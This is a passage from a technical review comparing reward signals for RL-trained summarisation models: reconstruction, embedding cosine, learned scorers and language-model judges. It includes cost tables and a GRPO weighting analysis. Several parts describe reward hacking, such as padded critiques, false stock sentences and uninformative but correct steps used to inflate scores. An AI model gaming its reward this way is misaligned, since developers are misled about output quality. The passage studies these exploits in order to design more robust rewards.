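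This reward tests directly whether information has survived, but hiding blocks at random treats every part of the history as equally important. That suits an agent, which may later need an obscure file name, better than a newspaper reader. *The Summary Loop* hid the words most distinctive of an article, using distinctiveness as a rough measure of importance. Laban and colleagues found that human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries raised the share of correctly filled blanks by 39 percentage points, compared with 32 for the first 46 words of the article. The measure can therefore give credit for content in new wording. On another news dataset, the opening words scored slightly higher than the human-written summaries.

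Repeating a fact should add little to a reconstruction, but the length penalty barely discourages it. A repeated sentence that takes up 5 per cent of the maximum length adds 0.005 to the penalty. A false statement lowers precision only if the frozen model uses it to fill a gap, so an error about a visible part of the history may go unpenalised.

### Costs, coverage and known exploits

In the table, a small learned scorer means a network like PrefBERT or the one trained on the 2,500 ratings.

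| | Embedding cosine | Small learned scorer | Language-model judge | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per summary | One encoder run | One encoder run | One or more runs of a large model | A model rewrites the hidden text and a judge checks it |
| Data | Reference or source | 2,500 to 19,000 ratings; PrefBERT also needs references | No new ratings, but some to check the judge; detailed checks used key facts | Source texts only |
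| Coverage | Weak to moderate agreement with people | Almost none on TAC-2008 | Human-rated gain of 0.06 | Better results for agents; no human ratings |
| Redundancy | Seldom tested; formulas can favour repetition | Six redundant summaries fell to two | Good agreement when asked to count distinct points | Only a small length cost |
| Factual consistency | Often misses small changes of meaning | Not tested separately | Moderate agreement; large human-rated gain after training | Indirect check |
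| Known exploits | None confirmed in summarisation | None confirmed, though PrefBERT's policy used far more markdown | Padded and repeated critiques in a related task | False stock sentences in the Summary Loop |

The cosine saves the expense of collecting ratings, but it does not necessarily take less computation than a small learned scorer. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, while the encoder that Pappone and colleagues used for their cosine has 600 million. Larger learned rewards take more computation, and Chang and colleagues report that BLEU was up to 48 times faster than their 8-billion-parameter model. Fitting a reward to human judgements also does not make it safe to optimise without limit, since quality also fell under heavy optimisation of the learned rewards in Stiennon and colleagues' work.

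### The case for keeping an embedding term

Combining two imperfect scores can work better than using either alone if they make different mistakes. When Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a learned reward on a common scale and averaged them, the average agreed with people more often than either score did. In the multi-document experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues, adding ROUGE to the topic reward raised the policy's wins over the supervised model from 121 to 149 of 200 comparisons, though GPT-4.1 was again judging mainly topics.

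The benefit depends on how closely the scores agree with each other. Suppose that a learned reward has a correlation of 0.505 with quality and a cosine 0.33, and that a developer averages the two after giving them equal spread. If ρ is the correlation between the scores, the average has a correlation with quality of

(0.505 + 0.33) / √(2 + 2ρ)

This is 0.56 if ρ is 0.1 and 0.47 if ρ is 0.6. Adding the cosine with equal weight helps only when ρ is below about 0.37. With a smaller weight, it would still help at higher values of ρ. A developer can measure ρ on the starting policy's summaries without any new ratings, but needs some to estimate the other two correlations.

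An embedding may be more useful for comparing the summary's sentences with one another. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a model that exploited a reward for faithful reasoning steps by writing correct steps that added no information. The fix compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier one, and treats the new sentence as redundant if their similarity exceeds a threshold and a checker has marked it correct. Using only the closest match avoids adding up penalties for every related sentence. In the bridge example, a threshold of 0.9 would flag the paraphrase, at 0.95, but not the separate fact about cost, at 0.8, though real encoders may not separate the two so clearly.

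### The case against

Under GRPO, a cosine reward with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose a judge gives four summaries the same grade, and the developer adds one tenth of their cosines, which are 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. Only the cosines differ, so GRPO rescales them to the same advantages they would have at full weight, from −1.34 to +1.34. If the judge's grades differ by a full point, the cosines hardly matter. The embedding term therefore has the most influence when the judge, which is the better scorer, grades the summaries equally.

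This does little harm if the encoder's errors are random, but if it consistently scores vague or repetitive summaries higher, every tie pushes the policy further towards such summaries. Omitting the division by the standard deviation would keep these updates small. Applying the embedding term only above a threshold, as in the redundancy penalty, would leave most ties unbroken.

Adding the cosine to the reward also removes it as an independent check. If the developer trains only on a judge's grades and monitors the cosine separately, a sudden drop in similarity can show that the policy has drifted away from the document or the reference. Once training rewards the cosine, the policy can keep it high while the summaries get worse.
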